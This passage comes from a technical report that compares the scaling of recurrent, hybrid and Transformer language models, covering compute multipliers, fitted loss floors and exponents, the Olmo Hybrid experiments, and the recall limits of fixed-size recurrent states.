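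The fits imply a larger multiplier. If models of equal size reach equal loss, a Transformer with 1 billion parameters needs 1.8 × 10^20 FLOPs to reach the loss that an xLSTM reaches with 0.9 × 10^20, a factor of two. Mixing takes less compute in xLSTM, which explains a factor of 1.4. The rest comes from data, because the best Transformer of that size trains on 22.8 billion tokens and the best xLSTM on 16.4 billion. Either xLSTM learns somewhat more from each token, or models of equal size don't reach quite the same loss.

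According to Hoffmann's law, the extra 6.4 billion tokens would lower the loss by about 0.05 nats, which could easily pass for scatter around the line on a chart. The multiplier at 1 billion parameters is therefore best taken as between 1.4 and 2.

### How the advantage depends on context length

xLSTM's advantage should grow with context length, because attention needs more compute per token as the context grows and the mLSTM does not. Beck and colleagues repeated the second set of runs at context lengths of 2,048 and 16,384 tokens, with fewer compute budgets. The best configurations for 10^20 FLOPs, shown below, come from their fits.

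| Context length | Best Transformer | Best xLSTM |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.81 billion parameters, 21 billion tokens | 1.11 billion parameters, 16 billion tokens |
| 8,192 | 0.72 billion parameters, 18 billion tokens | 1.05 billion parameters, 18 billion tokens |
| 16,384 | 0.61 billion parameters, 15 billion tokens | 1.05 billion parameters, 17 billion tokens |

As the context grows, attention uses up compute that the Transformer could have spent on parameters and on text, so it loses both.

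For models with 1 billion parameters, the table compares the corresponding multipliers with those predicted from operation counts alone, again assuming that equal size means equal loss.

| Context length | Multiplier from the fits | Predicted from cheaper mixing alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 8,192 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 16,384 | 2.6 | 1.8 |

Both columns rise with context length, which supports the explanation that xLSTM's mixing takes less compute. But attention adds only 10% to the Transformer's compute at 2,048 tokens, so most of the apparent advantage there must come from something else. Beck and colleagues report the shared line for 8,192 tokens, and it may be less accurate at 2,048. If it holds there, xLSTM also learns more per token than the Transformer.

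How the multiplier changes with model size is even less certain. In the fits at 8,192 tokens, it falls from 2.4 at 100 million parameters to 1.9 at 2 billion, as expected from the compute that attention uses. At 16,384 tokens, it stays near 2.6 over the same range, even though attention uses more compute there and the fall should be at least as clear. Extending the 8,192-token fits to 175 billion parameters gives a multiplier of 1.3, but the largest compute budget behind those fits is 6 × 10^20 FLOPs, less than a thousandth of what a Transformer of that size would need.

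### Is the comparison fair to the Transformer?

Three of the paper's five authors, including Sepp Hochreiter, who co-invented the LSTM, are affiliated with NXAI, the company that develops xLSTM. They also based the training recipe for both architectures on the one for their own 7-billion-parameter xLSTM. For the runs with fixed token ratios, they list two learning rates for xLSTM at four of the six model sizes, but for the Transformer at only two sizes. A Transformer specialist might have reached lower Transformer losses with the same budget.

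In reply, Beck and colleagues note that their best Transformer size grows as compute to the power 0.575, close to the 0.571 that Porian and colleagues had found, with a confidence interval from 0.56 to 0.59. The match is reassuring about the method, since errors in counting compute or in the learning-rate schedule would have changed the exponent. It is weaker evidence that the Transformers were well trained. The exponent describes how to divide compute between model size and training data, so a recipe that raised every Transformer's loss by the same proportion would leave it unchanged. Also, Porian and colleagues got 0.571 before they tuned the learning rate, batch size and optimizer for each model size. After tuning, the exponent fell to about 0.5. Beck and colleagues acknowledge this and say that such tuning would have taken too much compute at their scale.

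They have published their code and the data from their runs, so anyone can refit the curves. But other researchers can't tell from those data how much a better Transformer recipe would have helped.

The Llama-2 design is also an older baseline. Many newer Transformers let several query heads share one set of keys and values. This saves memory when generating text but would barely reduce training compute, because the number of comparisons stays the same. Restricting some layers to nearby tokens would reduce training compute, as would skipping comparisons between unrelated texts. Beck and colleagues pack shorter documents together to fill each sequence, and they count comparisons between every token and all earlier tokens in the sequence, even those from a different document. A Transformer that avoided these comparisons would trail xLSTM by less at long context lengths.

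Graphics cards don't seem to run xLSTM's recurrence slowly, so comparing architectures by operation count should not give xLSTM an unfair advantage. In tests of how fast trained models process a prompt, the two architectures performed a similar number of operations per second. With prompts of about 16,000 tokens, xLSTM produced its first token in 30% to 50% less time than a Transformer of the same size.

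The survey in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* shows that both architectures' exponents are ordinary for fits without a loss floor. But Barkeshli and colleagues object to omitting the floor, because a loss with a floor should curve on a log-log plot.

Beck and colleagues also fitted the first set of runs with a law that includes a floor,

L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

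which is Hoffmann's law with an additional exponent γ. For xLSTM, the fitted floor E is between 1.07 and 1.20 nats, depending on how much weight the fitting method gives to outliers. The same steps as for Hoffmann's law give a frontier exponent of γαβ/(α + β), which comes to between 0.082 and 0.088. So including a floor nearly doubles xLSTM's exponent and brings it close to the values of about 0.09 to 0.11 that Porian and colleagues and Gundlach and colleagues found for Transformers. The agreement is only rough, since the studies used different text and the floor here is unusually low.

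### Results from other groups

Comparisons by researchers with no stake in xLSTM give mixed results. In the runs by Danieli and colleagues, Mamba2's loss was 0.03 nats lower than the Transformer's at 400 million parameters and 0.10 nats lower at 7 billion. If the loss floor were between 1.7 and 1.9 nats, Mamba2's scaling exponent would be 25% to 32% higher than the Transformer's.

Using less compute for mixing can't explain that lead, because it appears at equal size and equal data. The doubts about how well the largest Transformer was tuned apply here too, but the lead was already growing across the three smaller sizes, so a single bad run doesn't fully explain it. A Transformer recipe that worked less well as models grew could fully explain it.

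Saunders, Ren and He (2026) report a less favorable result for recurrence in *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models*. They studied networks whose units exchange on-off signals, and used a Transformer and RWKV, a linear recurrent model from 2023, as ordinary baselines. They trained both baselines on educational web text with a context of 1,024 tokens, tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture, and found the best model size for each at four compute budgets.

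| Compute (FLOPs) | Transformer loss | RWKV loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^17 | 3.195 | 3.363 | 0.168 |
| 10^18 | 3.012 | 3.177 | 0.166 |
| 3 × 10^18 | 2.878 | 3.030 | 0.151 |
| 10^19 | 2.671 | 2.835 | 0.164 |

Saunders and colleagues describe the gap as a penalty of the RWKV design that does not change with compute. But a constant gap in nats is different from a constant compute multiplier. If both architectures have the same loss floor, parallel lines would make the gap shrink as compute grows, as Hawk's did. With a floor of 1.7 nats, the first and last rows give exponents of 0.123 for the Transformer and 0.109 for RWKV, so RWKV's exponent is 88% of the Transformer's.

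That difference may be noise. Interpolating between the Transformer's losses shows that it could match RWKV's loss with about a third of RWKV's compute at 10^18 FLOPs, and with between a third and two fifths at 10^19. The runs cover only one and a half orders of magnitude of compute, with a single run for each configuration. Leaving attention out of the compute count favors the Transformer by less than a quarter even in the narrowest models, far too little to explain a threefold gap.

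Gu and Dao also included RWKV in their 2023 curves, and by their account no recurrent model before Mamba matched Transformer++. The two studies together suggest that RWKV's disadvantage comes from its particular design and not from linear recurrence in general. At around 10^19 FLOPs, an RWKV model needs roughly three times as much compute as a Transformer, whereas Beck and colleagues' fits suggest an xLSTM needs about half as much, although with a context eight times as long. A 5% difference in exponent would produce a gap that large between recurrent designs only over many orders of magnitude of compute.

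## What happens when recurrence and attention are combined?

A hybrid model combines recurrent and attention layers, usually with more recurrent layers than attention layers. In the best-documented study, a Transformer needs roughly 1.7 times as much compute as a hybrid to reach the same loss. How this advantage changes in larger models depends mainly on the loss floors, which the study could not measure precisely.

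### Hybrids in use by 2026

Recurrent layers save memory and compute on long texts, and attention layers compensate for the recurrent layers' weakness at recall. With 32,000 tokens of context, a full attention layer with the dimensions used in Olmo 3, an openly released Transformer, stores 512 mebibytes of keys and values. A recurrent layer in the hybrid version of that model stores about one mebibyte in total.

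*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists several hybrids from large developers, including Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Qwen 3.5, Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear, and Nvidia's Nemotron models. Attention makes up 8% of the layers in Nemotron-H, 15% in Nemotron 3 Nano and 25% in Kimi Linear. Comparing these models can't show how hybrids scale, because their developers trained them on different text and very different amounts of it, from 6 trillion tokens for Kimi Linear to 25 trillion for Nemotron 3 Nano.

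### Scaling evidence from 2024

Griffin, the hybrid that De and colleagues trained alongside the purely recurrent Hawk, alternates two recurrent layers with one attention layer. Each attention layer covers only the latest 1,024 tokens, so the model's memory stays bounded however long the text is. Replacing a third of the recurrent layers with local attention was enough to bring held-out loss from slightly above the Transformer's to below it at every compute budget, for models from 100 million to 7 billion parameters. As with Hawk, there are no fitted exponents to show whether Griffin's lead grows with compute.

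Poli, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures*, trained more than 500 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and searched for the best model size at each compute budget. Their hybrids combined attention with Mamba or with Hyena, a layer built on long convolutions. At equal compute, the best new designs had up to 20% lower perplexity (0.22 nats lower loss) than the strongest existing architectures. Some of these designs also used mixture-of-experts layers, which apply only part of their parameters to each token, so mixing layer types does not account for the whole improvement.

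Poli and colleagues found that the best share of attention layers was 25% at every compute budget. In all their architectures, perplexity fell roughly as total state size to the power of −0.28, so doubling the state was associated with 18% lower perplexity. Larger models have both larger states and more parameters, so this relation doesn't isolate the effect of state size.

### The Olmo Hybrid experiment

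Merrill and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI, compared a Transformer based on Olmo 3, a purely recurrent model made of Gated DeltaNet layers, and a hybrid with three Gated DeltaNet layers for each attention layer.

Gated DeltaNet stores values under keys in a matrix S, as the mLSTM does, but it can also erase. With keys k of length one and two gates a and b between 0 and 1, the update is

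S(t) = a(t) S(t−1) (I − 2b(t) k(t)k(t)ᵀ) + v(t) k(t)ᵀ

where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying both sides by the key k(t) shows what the layer now returns for that key, which is a(1 − 2b) times the old value, plus the new one. When b is 0.5, the new value replaces the old one entirely. An mLSTM can only fade its whole state, so a value stored under a key it has used before is added to whatever remains there.

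The team trained each architecture at seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, on the same text and with the same optimizer settings. They measured each model's loss at 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 tokens per parameter during a single training run. The learning rate stayed constant for most of the run, dropped to zero shortly before each measurement, and then went back up. The loss is an average over 11 held-out collections of text.

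Unlike the xLSTM study, the study by Merrill and colleagues started from a Transformer recipe, so any bias in the settings probably favors the Transformer. But they did not tune the settings separately for each architecture, and doing so could change the comparison.

### Three sets of exponents

The team fitted Hoffmann and colleagues' law, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, to the 35 measurements for each architecture. The last column gives the compute exponent, a = αβ/(α + β), which for the Transformer is 0.252 × 0.213 / 0.465 = 0.115. Brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

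| Architecture | Floor E | Size exponent α | Data exponent β | Compute exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1.65 (1.11 to 1.87) | 0.252 (0.14 to 0.34) | 0.213 (0.15 to 0.30) | 0.115 |
| Hybrid | 1.60 (1.25 to 1.72) | 0.226 (0.15 to 0.27) | 0.219 (0.18 to 0.27) | 0.111 |
| Pure Gated DeltaNet | 1.46 (1.16 to 1.75) | 0.183 (0.14 to 0.26) | 0.227 (0.19 to 0.26) | 0.101 |

By the point estimates, the Transformer's reducible loss falls fastest with compute and the purely recurrent model's slowest. But Merrill and colleagues call the exponents statistically indistinguishable because the intervals overlap almost completely. Varying only the Transformer's α across its interval would put its compute exponent between 0.084 and 0.131, a range that includes the other two models' exponents.

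The order of the exponents also matches the order of the floors. A lower assumed floor gives a lower exponent, so the fits may have divided the same curve differently between floor and exponent. Subtracting a common floor of 1.6 nats from the fitted frontier losses at 10^18 and 10^21 FLOPs gives an exponent of 0.112 for all three architectures, so the data are compatible with parallel lines.

The results are also compatible with lines that diverge considerably. If the loss floors were equal and the exponents were 0.115 and 0.101, the compute multiplier between the Transformer and the purely recurrent model would change fourfold over five orders of magnitude of compute. The exponents are indistinguishable only in the sense that the experiment is too small to show whether they differ.

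The intervals may even be too narrow. Merrill and colleagues calculated them by resampling the 35 measurements as if they were independent, but each architecture had only seven runs. A run that went unusually well or badly would affect all five of its measurements.

### The hybrid's lead at equal compute

The table gives the losses that the fits predict when each architecture has its best model size. Negative differences favor the hybrid.

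| Compute (FLOPs) | Transformer | Hybrid | Pure Gated DeltaNet | Hybrid minus Transformer, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 3.57 | 3.46 | 3.53 | −0.19 to −0.05 |
| 10^20 | 2.78 | 2.71 | 2.76 | −0.10 to −0.04 |
| 10^22 | 2.31 | 2.27 | 2.27 | −0.14 to +0.06 |

Up to 10^20 FLOPs, the intervals for the hybrid's lead over the Transformer exclude zero, so the lead is fairly secure. At 10^22 FLOPs, about ten times the compute of the largest run, the central estimate is a lead of 0.042 nats, but the interval runs from 0.14 nats better than the Transformer to 0.06 nats worse. By the Transformer's fit, the Transformer could need anything from eight times the hybrid's compute to less than half of it to match the hybrid's loss. The purely recurrent model's lead is smaller, and its interval includes zero at every budget.

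xLSTM's advantage came partly from using less compute to mix information across tokens. That doesn't explain these leads, because the calculation estimates compute for all three architectures as C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The leading models reach lower loss at the same N × D.

Even the frontiers at moderate compute are partly extrapolated. At 10^20 FLOPs, the fits put the best Transformer at 1.6 billion parameters and 10.2 billion tokens, and the best hybrid at 2.2 billion parameters and 7.4 billion tokens. These are about six and three tokens per parameter, respectively, but the experiment included no models trained on fewer than ten. The predicted losses are probably still close, because loss changes slowly near the best model size. Beck and colleagues tested their optimum more directly, by training models both smaller and larger than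 it.

### Fixing the exponents

Merrill and colleagues repeated the fits with α and β fixed at 0.22 for every architecture, to compare the architectures more precisely. This makes every compute exponent 0.11 by assumption, so these fits are not evidence that the exponents are equal.

The hybrid and the Transformer differ most clearly in the data coefficient B, which is 83.7 for the hybrid (interval 80.2 to 87.1) and 94.9 for the Transformer (88.7 to 102.0). The hybrid's coefficient for model size is only about 2% lower, which is within the margin of error. Merrill and colleagues conclude that the hybrid's main advantage is learning more from each token, and they offer a theory of why a more expressive architecture would have a lower coefficient but the same exponent.

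The hybrid's coefficient B is 12% lower than the Transformer's, so the Transformer needs (94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22) = 1.8 times as many tokens to shrink the term B/D^0.22 to the same size. The hybrid's overall saving is smaller because the same fit gives it a slightly higher loss floor, 1.58 nats compared with 1.55.

### Do the savings grow with scale?

Merrill and colleagues report that the hybrid's token savings "grow steadily" with model size, from 1.3 times fewer tokens at 1 billion parameters to 1.9 times fewer at 70 billion. This seems to contradict the finding that the exponents are indistinguishable, but the way they calculated the savings explains most of the conflict. They used the first set of fits to estimate how many tokens a model of each size would need to reach a loss of 2.474 nats, the lowest in the experiment.

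| Parameters | Transformer's tokens | Hybrid's tokens | Savings, 95% interval | Transformer's compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 777 billion | 587 billion | 1.32 (0.67 to 4.02) | 4.7 × 10^21 |
| 7 billion | 35 billion | 21 billion | 1.68 (0.91 to 3.47) | 1.5 × 10^21 |
| 70 billion | 9.0 billion | 4.8 billion | 1.89 (0.71 to 5.81) | 3.8 × 10^21 |

The models get larger down the table, while the loss stays the same and the amount of text shrinks. The 70-billion-parameter Transformer is trained on one token for every eight parameters and uses less compute than the 1-billion-parameter one. The table therefore shows how the savings change when developers reach one fixed loss with larger models and less text, not what happens as they use more compute. The savings would vary in this way even if the exponents for compute were exactly equal.

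The fitted constants explain the rise. At 1 billion parameters, the floor and the size term account for most of the 2.474 nats, leaving about 0.25 nats for the Transformer's data term and 0.22 for the hybrid's. The hybrid therefore needs a smaller data term, which offsets part of its advantage. At 70 billion parameters, the size terms have shrunk and both architectures have about 0.62 nats left. Their data coefficients in these fits are nearly equal, at 83 and 82, so almost all of the factor of 1.9 comes from the data exponents, 0.219 for the hybrid and 0.213 for the Transformer. That difference of 0.006 is much smaller than the uncertainty in either exponent, which is why the interval for the savings runs from 0.71 to 5.81. Of the six model sizes with reported savings, only the one with 3 billion parameters has an interval that excludes 1.

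A better test is the compute multiplier along the frontier, which is the Transformer's compute divided by the compute the hybrid needs to reach the same loss. It can be calculated from both sets of fits.

| Transformer's compute (FLOPs) | Multiplier, exponents fitted separately | Multiplier, exponents fixed at 0.22 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 10^20 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 10^22 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 10^23 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

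The two sets of fits agree within the range of the data but disagree beyond it. The multiplier is almost flat when the exponents are fitted separately, starting to rise only at the highest budgets, but it falls when the exponents are fixed. Rounding in the published constants could shift the last entries by a few tenths, but it doesn't change the direction.

The disagreement comes from the floors. In the first set of fits, the hybrid has the lower floor, so the Transformer needs ever more compute to match it as the Transformer's loss approaches its own floor. In the second set, the Transformer has the lower floor. Merrill and colleagues say the hybrid's lower floor was probably an artifact of the fitting. Without it, their projection that the compute savings grow at low losses has little support. If both architectures have the same floor and the same exponent, the Transformer needs about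 1.7 times as much compute as the hybrid at every scale.

### Which recurrent layer, and how much attention?

Merrill and colleagues also varied the design of the hybrid and scored the models on mathematics, code and question-answering problems. The score is the average number of bits per byte needed to encode the correct answers, and lower is better.

| Architecture | 60 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
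|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1.155 | 0.682 |
| Pure Gated DeltaNet | 1.080 | 0.677 |
| Gated DeltaNet, 50% attention | 1.093 | 0.674 |
| Gated DeltaNet, 25% attention | 1.077 | 0.669 |
| Gated DeltaNet, 12.5% attention | 1.082 | 0.675 |
| Pure Mamba2 | 1.146 | 0.718 |
| Mamba2, 25% attention | 1.130 | 0.698 |

The choice of 25% attention agrees with Poli and colleagues' result, although the differences between the Gated DeltaNet hybrids are too small to rank them with confidence. The type of recurrent layer matters more. At 1 billion parameters, the Mamba2 hybrid did worse than the Transformer, so adding recurrence doesn't always help. A 25% hybrid labeled 760 million parameters actually has 948 million, because Gated DeltaNet layers are larger than attention layers of the same width. The scaling fits use exact parameter counts to correct for this, but the scores in this table are uncorrected.

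The Mamba2 result conflicts with Danieli and colleagues' runs, in which Mamba2 had a lower loss than the Transformer at every size. One possible reason is that Merrill and colleagues added separate feed-forward layers to Mamba2, which is not the standard design. Implementation clearly matters, since an earlier version of Merrill and colleagues' paper gave pure Mamba2 scores between 2.37 and 3.55, several times worse than the revised ones.

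### The 7-billion-parameter run

The team then trained a 7.0-billion-parameter hybrid on about 6 trillion tokens to compare it with Olmo 3, an existing 6.8-billion-parameter model with a similar amount of training. Three quarters of Olmo 3's layers use attention limited to a window of recent tokens. The hybrid replaces these with Gated DeltaNet layers and keeps the full attention layers. In tests before the run, the two models trained at nearly the same speed.

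The hybrid reached Olmo 3's final loss on Common Crawl, a collection of web pages, with 35% fewer tokens. It matched Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, with 49% fewer. Those savings correspond to multipliers of 1.5 and 2.0. On six other benchmarks, the hybrid needed 19% to 58% fewer tokens.

Such large savings can come from a very small difference in loss. At 870 tokens per parameter, Olmo 3 was far past the compute-optimal amount of data, and its loss was falling slowly. According to the Transformer's fit, stopping 35% earlier would have raised its average held-out loss by only about 0.015 nats.

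Other changes could have produced a difference of that size. The hybrid used an improved mixture of training text, taken from the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, and a different learning-rate schedule. Merrill and colleagues report similar trends with the original mixture, but only for the early part of training. The hybrid also trained more smoothly, while spikes in the size of Olmo 3's parameter updates became more frequent. Some of the gain may therefore come from more stable training rather than from a better way of using context.

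After this stage, the hybrid was ahead on the mathematics and multiple-choice benchmarks but behind on code, where it scored 17.1 compared with 19.6, and on general question answering. After further training on selected text, it was ahead in all five areas.

The large models also test the scaling fits, which had used models of at most about 1 billion parameters.

| Model | Training tokens | Predicted loss | Observed loss |
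|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | 5.9 trillion | 2.16 | 2.17 |
| Olmo Hybrid, 7 billion parameters | 5.5 trillion | 2.14 | 2.14 |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters | 5.5 trillion | 2.05 | 2.02 |

The predictions for the two smaller models were off by only 0.3%, even though these runs used more than 200 times the compute of the largest run included in the fits. The error for the 32-billion-parameter Transformer was 1.7%, or 0.034 nats. That is a small share of the total loss but about 8% of the reducible loss, and it is nearly as large as the hybrid's predicted lead of 0.042 nats at 10^22 FLOPs.

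The largest Transformer did better than its fit predicted, perhaps because the fitted floor of 1.65 nats is too high. A lower floor would weaken the case that savings grow with compute. A 32-billion-parameter hybrid trained on the same text and schedule as Olmo 3 would be a much stronger test.

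## What does a fixed-size memory cost as models grow?

A recurrent model's state takes up the same space after 100,000 tokens as after ten, so on a long enough text the model must lose details that a Transformer keeps. How much this hurts the recurrent model's predictions depends on how much the state can hold and how often the text refers back to those details. Training also matters, because some recurrent models have room for material that they never learn to retrieve.

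### Three sizes of memory

The language models in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (Lindqvist and Orvieto, 2026) have a width of 1,024 and a context of 4,096 tokens. An LSTM layer of that width carries 1,024 numbers in its cell and 1,024 in its output. A linear recurrent layer with eight heads carries eight 128 × 128 matrices. An attention layer stores a key and a value of 1,024 numbers each for every token.

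| Type of memory | Numbers per layer | Same space in an attention cache |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM's cell and output | 2,048 | 1 token |
| Matrix state, eight heads | 131,072 | 64 tokens |
| Attention cache, full context | 8,388,608 | 4,096 tokens |

The LSTM can't easily carry as much memory, because its recurrent weights grow with the square of its width. To carry 131,072 numbers, it would need a width of 65,536 and about 17 billion recurrent weights in a single layer. A matrix state avoids this growth in weights because the outer product of a short key vector and a short value vector fills a whole matrix.

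Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved that a recurrent model can't reliably copy a random text unless its state has about as many bits as the text. When the model starts to write the copy, it has only its state to work from. If two different texts leave it in the same state, it writes the same copy for both, and that copy is wrong for at least one of them. This limit still allows long copies. Jelassi and colleagues point out that a state of 1,000 32-bit numbers could hold at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000.

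### Stored items interfere

A matrix state runs into trouble long before it runs out of bits. Suppose it holds n pairs of keys and values, all vectors of length one, and the query equals the key of pair j. The readout is then

S k(j) = v(j) + the sum over all other pairs i of (k(i) · k(j)) v(i)

The unwanted terms vanish only if the keys are perpendicular to one another, which is possible for at most 128 keys when each key has 128 entries.

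A rough estimate shows how many pairs the state can hold anyway. To identify the value, the model compares the readout with the vector of every candidate, and the right one scores about 1. If the keys and values point in random directions and the state has s entries, each unwanted pair changes a wrong candidate's score by about 1/√s, up or down. Together, n pairs change it by about √(n/s). With V candidates, the highest wrong score is about √(2 ln V) times as large as that. Recall therefore works while n is below about

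s / (2 ln V)

*On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues, 2026) derives a law of this form for a simplified Mamba layer, along with a matching lower bound. The state must grow linearly with the number of facts but only logarithmically with the vocabulary size.

Lindqvist and Orvieto found the same pattern in trained models. They gave single-layer models a list of random key-value pairs and asked for the values. With a vocabulary of 8,192, half of which were values, the models retrieved about s/32 pairs, roughly half as many as the estimate above allows. With a vocabulary of 32,768, they retrieved s/36. Changing the parameter count 16-fold at a fixed state size made little difference.

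For the example model, s/36 is about 3,600 pairs per layer. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained a single layer of DeltaNet, the ungated predecessor of Gated DeltaNet, for this task, and it came close to that number, retrieving 3,442 of 4,096 pairs in a context of 16,000 tokens.

### Is state size the LSTM's real weakness?

*M²RNN* makes the case that LSTMs and GRUs fell behind because their states are small, not because their updates are nonlinear. Its own layer tests this by combining a nonlinear update with a matrix state H:

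Z(t) = tanh(H(t−1) W + k(t) v(t)ᵀ)

H(t) = f(t) H(t−1) + (1 − f(t)) Z(t)

Here W is a learned matrix, and the gate f depends only on the input. With 410 million parameters, this nonlinear layer had a perplexity of 22.92 on Wikipedia articles, almost the same as the linear Mamba2's 22.93, which suggests that nonlinearity isn't the problem. Gated DeltaNet, with a state three times as large, did slightly better at 22.70, and a GRU did worse at 25.80.

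A second experiment separates the matrix state from the gate.

| Forget gate | Matrix state | Numbers in the state | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 1,360 | 33.45 |
| yes | no | 1,360 | 26.95 |
| no | yes | 86,016 | 26.41 |
| yes | yes | 86,016 | 22.97 |

The gate alone lowers the loss by 0.22 nats, the matrix alone by 0.24, and the two together by 0.38. *M²RNN* calls state size the primary driver, which is a little strong for these results, since the gate does nearly as much. But LSTMs already have gates, so the relevant comparison for them is between the second and fourth rows, where the larger state lowers the loss by another 0.16 nats.

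State size also affects loss within a fixed design. Quadrupling the state at a constant 410 million parameters lowered perplexity from 24.24 to 22.97, or about 0.027 nats per doubling. The 0.16-nat difference between states of 1,360 and 86,016 numbers spans six doublings, which gives the same rate. These are single runs, so the agreement may be partly luck. Still, the rate is only about a seventh of the 0.19 nats per doubling in Poli and colleagues' hybrid experiments, so most of the relation they found between state size and loss probably reflects model size.

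So the evidence supports a weaker version of the argument. Nonlinearity does no visible harm, while a small state raises average loss moderately and hurts retrieval more. On six tests of finding information in a document, the fourfold increase in state raised average accuracy from 19.8% to 25.9%.

### Which tokens account for the gap?

Losing details from the state should hurt predictions most where the text repeats something specific. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues tested this on the Pile in *Zoology* (2023). They looked at tokens that complete a two-token sequence seen earlier in the same text, such as the second "Rice" in a passage about Tim Rice, and excluded sequences that were common in training. These recall tokens made up 6.4% of the text but accounted for 82% of the average gap between attention and its rivals. An attention model with 70 million parameters predicted them better than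 a rival with 1.4 billion.

That rival, Hyena, mixes tokens by convolutions whose weights don't depend on the text, as do most designs in the study, so it is not a recurrent model in the usual sense. RWKV is the design closest to the recurrent models this report covers. At about 350 million parameters, its loss was 0.66 nats higher than attention's on recall tokens and 0.01 nats lower on all others.

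Newer recurrent models have a much smaller deficit. Lindqvist and Orvieto repeated the measurement with models of about 340 million parameters trained on educational web text. The table shows each model's loss minus a Transformer's.

| Model | Recall tokens | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gated linear attention | +0.22 | +0.02 |
| DeltaNet | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| Gated DeltaNet | +0.14 | +0.01 |
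| Kimi Delta Attention | +0.12 | −0.02 |

Kimi Delta Attention, the recurrent layer in Kimi Linear, is worse at recall over longer distances. Its deficit on recall tokens is 0.07 nats when the earlier pair is at most 511 tokens back and 0.33 nats when it is further back.

Recall tokens made up only 1.7% of this text. Both the text and the tokenizer contribute to the difference from 6.4%. With the tokenizer used in *Zoology*, Lindqvist and Orvieto counted 2.4% in their web text and 4.3% in the openly licensed part of the Pile. Comparing the same models on repetitive text will therefore favor Transformers more than comparing them on text that rarely repeats itself.

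### Too little room, or too little training?

Limited storage can't explain every failure of recall. Jelassi and colleagues trained Transformers and Mamba models with about 160 million parameters, and an LSTM with 40 million, to copy random strings of up to 300 letters. Mamba needed about 100 times as many examples as the Transformers, and the LSTM never learned the task. Yet 300 random letters contain only about 1,400 bits, enough to fill about 44 32-bit numbers. In a second test, Mamba and LSTM models that had learned to copy strings of up to 50 letters dropped to zero accuracy almost as soon as the strings got longer.

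Part of the recall deficit comes from the choice of learning rate. *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models* (Okpekpe and Orvieto, 2025) reports more than 3,000 training runs on recall and copying tasks. Attention worked over a wide range of learning rates. Mamba and Hyena failed at most rates but did almost perfectly within a narrow window, which the grid of rates in *Zoology* could miss. With a finer grid, Mamba solved recall tasks on sequences much longer than its width, although earlier results had suggested that it could not. Hyena still trailed attention at small widths, so the learning rate does not explain the whole deficit.

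Okpekpe and Orvieto also found that recurrent models gained most from greater width and attention models from greater depth. A one-layer Mamba could do the recall task, while a one-layer Transformer couldn't at any width. Many comparisons give recurrent models a Transformer's proportions to be fair, but this may put the recurrent models at a disadvantage in recall. The models in the study were small and the tasks artificial, so it isn't clear how narrow the window is when a large model trains on ordinary text.

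Ordinary text may also reward recall too little for a model to learn it. After standard training, Lindqvist and Orvieto had a DeltaNet language model and a Transformer reproduce a 2,048-token passage they had just read, predicting each token given the correct tokens before it. The Transformer predicted 95% of the tokens and DeltaNet 56%, not much more than the roughly 50% it could guess without having seen the passage. After extra training on copying, the same DeltaNet reproduced 4,096 tokens with 99.8% accuracy, so its memory had already been large enough for the shorter passage.

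That extra training ruined the model for other purposes, so they tried milder changes during the last fifth of standard training. They repeated some sentences later in the same context and gave more weight to tokens that a long context makes easier to predict. Together, these changes lowered the loss of all four recurrent models on distant recall tokens to that of a Transformer with standard training, but raised average perplexity on two other tests by 2.0. Transformers also improved with such training, so the changes don't remove the difference between the architectures. Since all the language models shared one peak learning rate, part of the original gap may come from tuning.

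Gates can also make a model worse at copying. When Lindqvist and Orvieto trained single layers to copy 4,096 random tokens, plain linear attention, which never erases anything, got 91% right. Kimi Delta Attention has a state of the same size and was the best of the four at predicting text, but it got only 49% right because its gates kept erasing what it had stored.

### What recurrent models do better

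Recall is the Transformer's strength, but a recurrent update suits tasks in which each step changes the result of the one before. In a Transformer, information passes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can do in sequence at each token. A recurrent model can apply each change as it reads. Merrill and colleagues tested both abilities with short programs whose last token the model had to predict:

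- In the state-tracking task, up to 64 lines of code reassign the values of five variables, and the model must give the final value of one.
- In the recall task, the model must look up one entry in a list of up to 64 bits.
- The combined task requires tracking the variables to find out which entry to look up.

The Transformer was perfect at recall, but its accuracy at state tracking fell quickly as the number of lines grew. Gated DeltaNet was nearly perfect at state tracking but got worse at recall as the list grew. The hybrid did well at both and was the only one of the three that remained reliable on the combined task.

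Merrill and colleagues also proved that a hybrid can solve the combined task at any length, while neither a Transformer nor a recurrent model alone can. The proof for Transformers assumes a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory. Not every recurrent model has the advantage in state tracking. Mamba has the same limit as Transformers, and Gated DeltaNet avoids it only in the version with a doubled erasing term, which can reverse the sign of a stored value as well as shrink it.

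Adding a few attention layers to a recurrent model substantially improves its recall. In *M²RNN*, models with 7 billion parameters and one attention layer in every eight averaged 51% to 56% on the six document tests. The Transformer scored 46%, and the purely recurrent models scored no more than 42%.

### If the state grows with the model

At a fixed context length, the shortage of storage should ease as models grow. If head size stays constant, a matrix state grows in proportion to the model's width, while the amount to remember in the text stays the same. At a width of 4,096, each layer's state would hold 524,288 numbers, enough for about 14,600 pairs by the s/36 rule. The larger state adds only modest compute because it has far fewer entries than the layer has weights.

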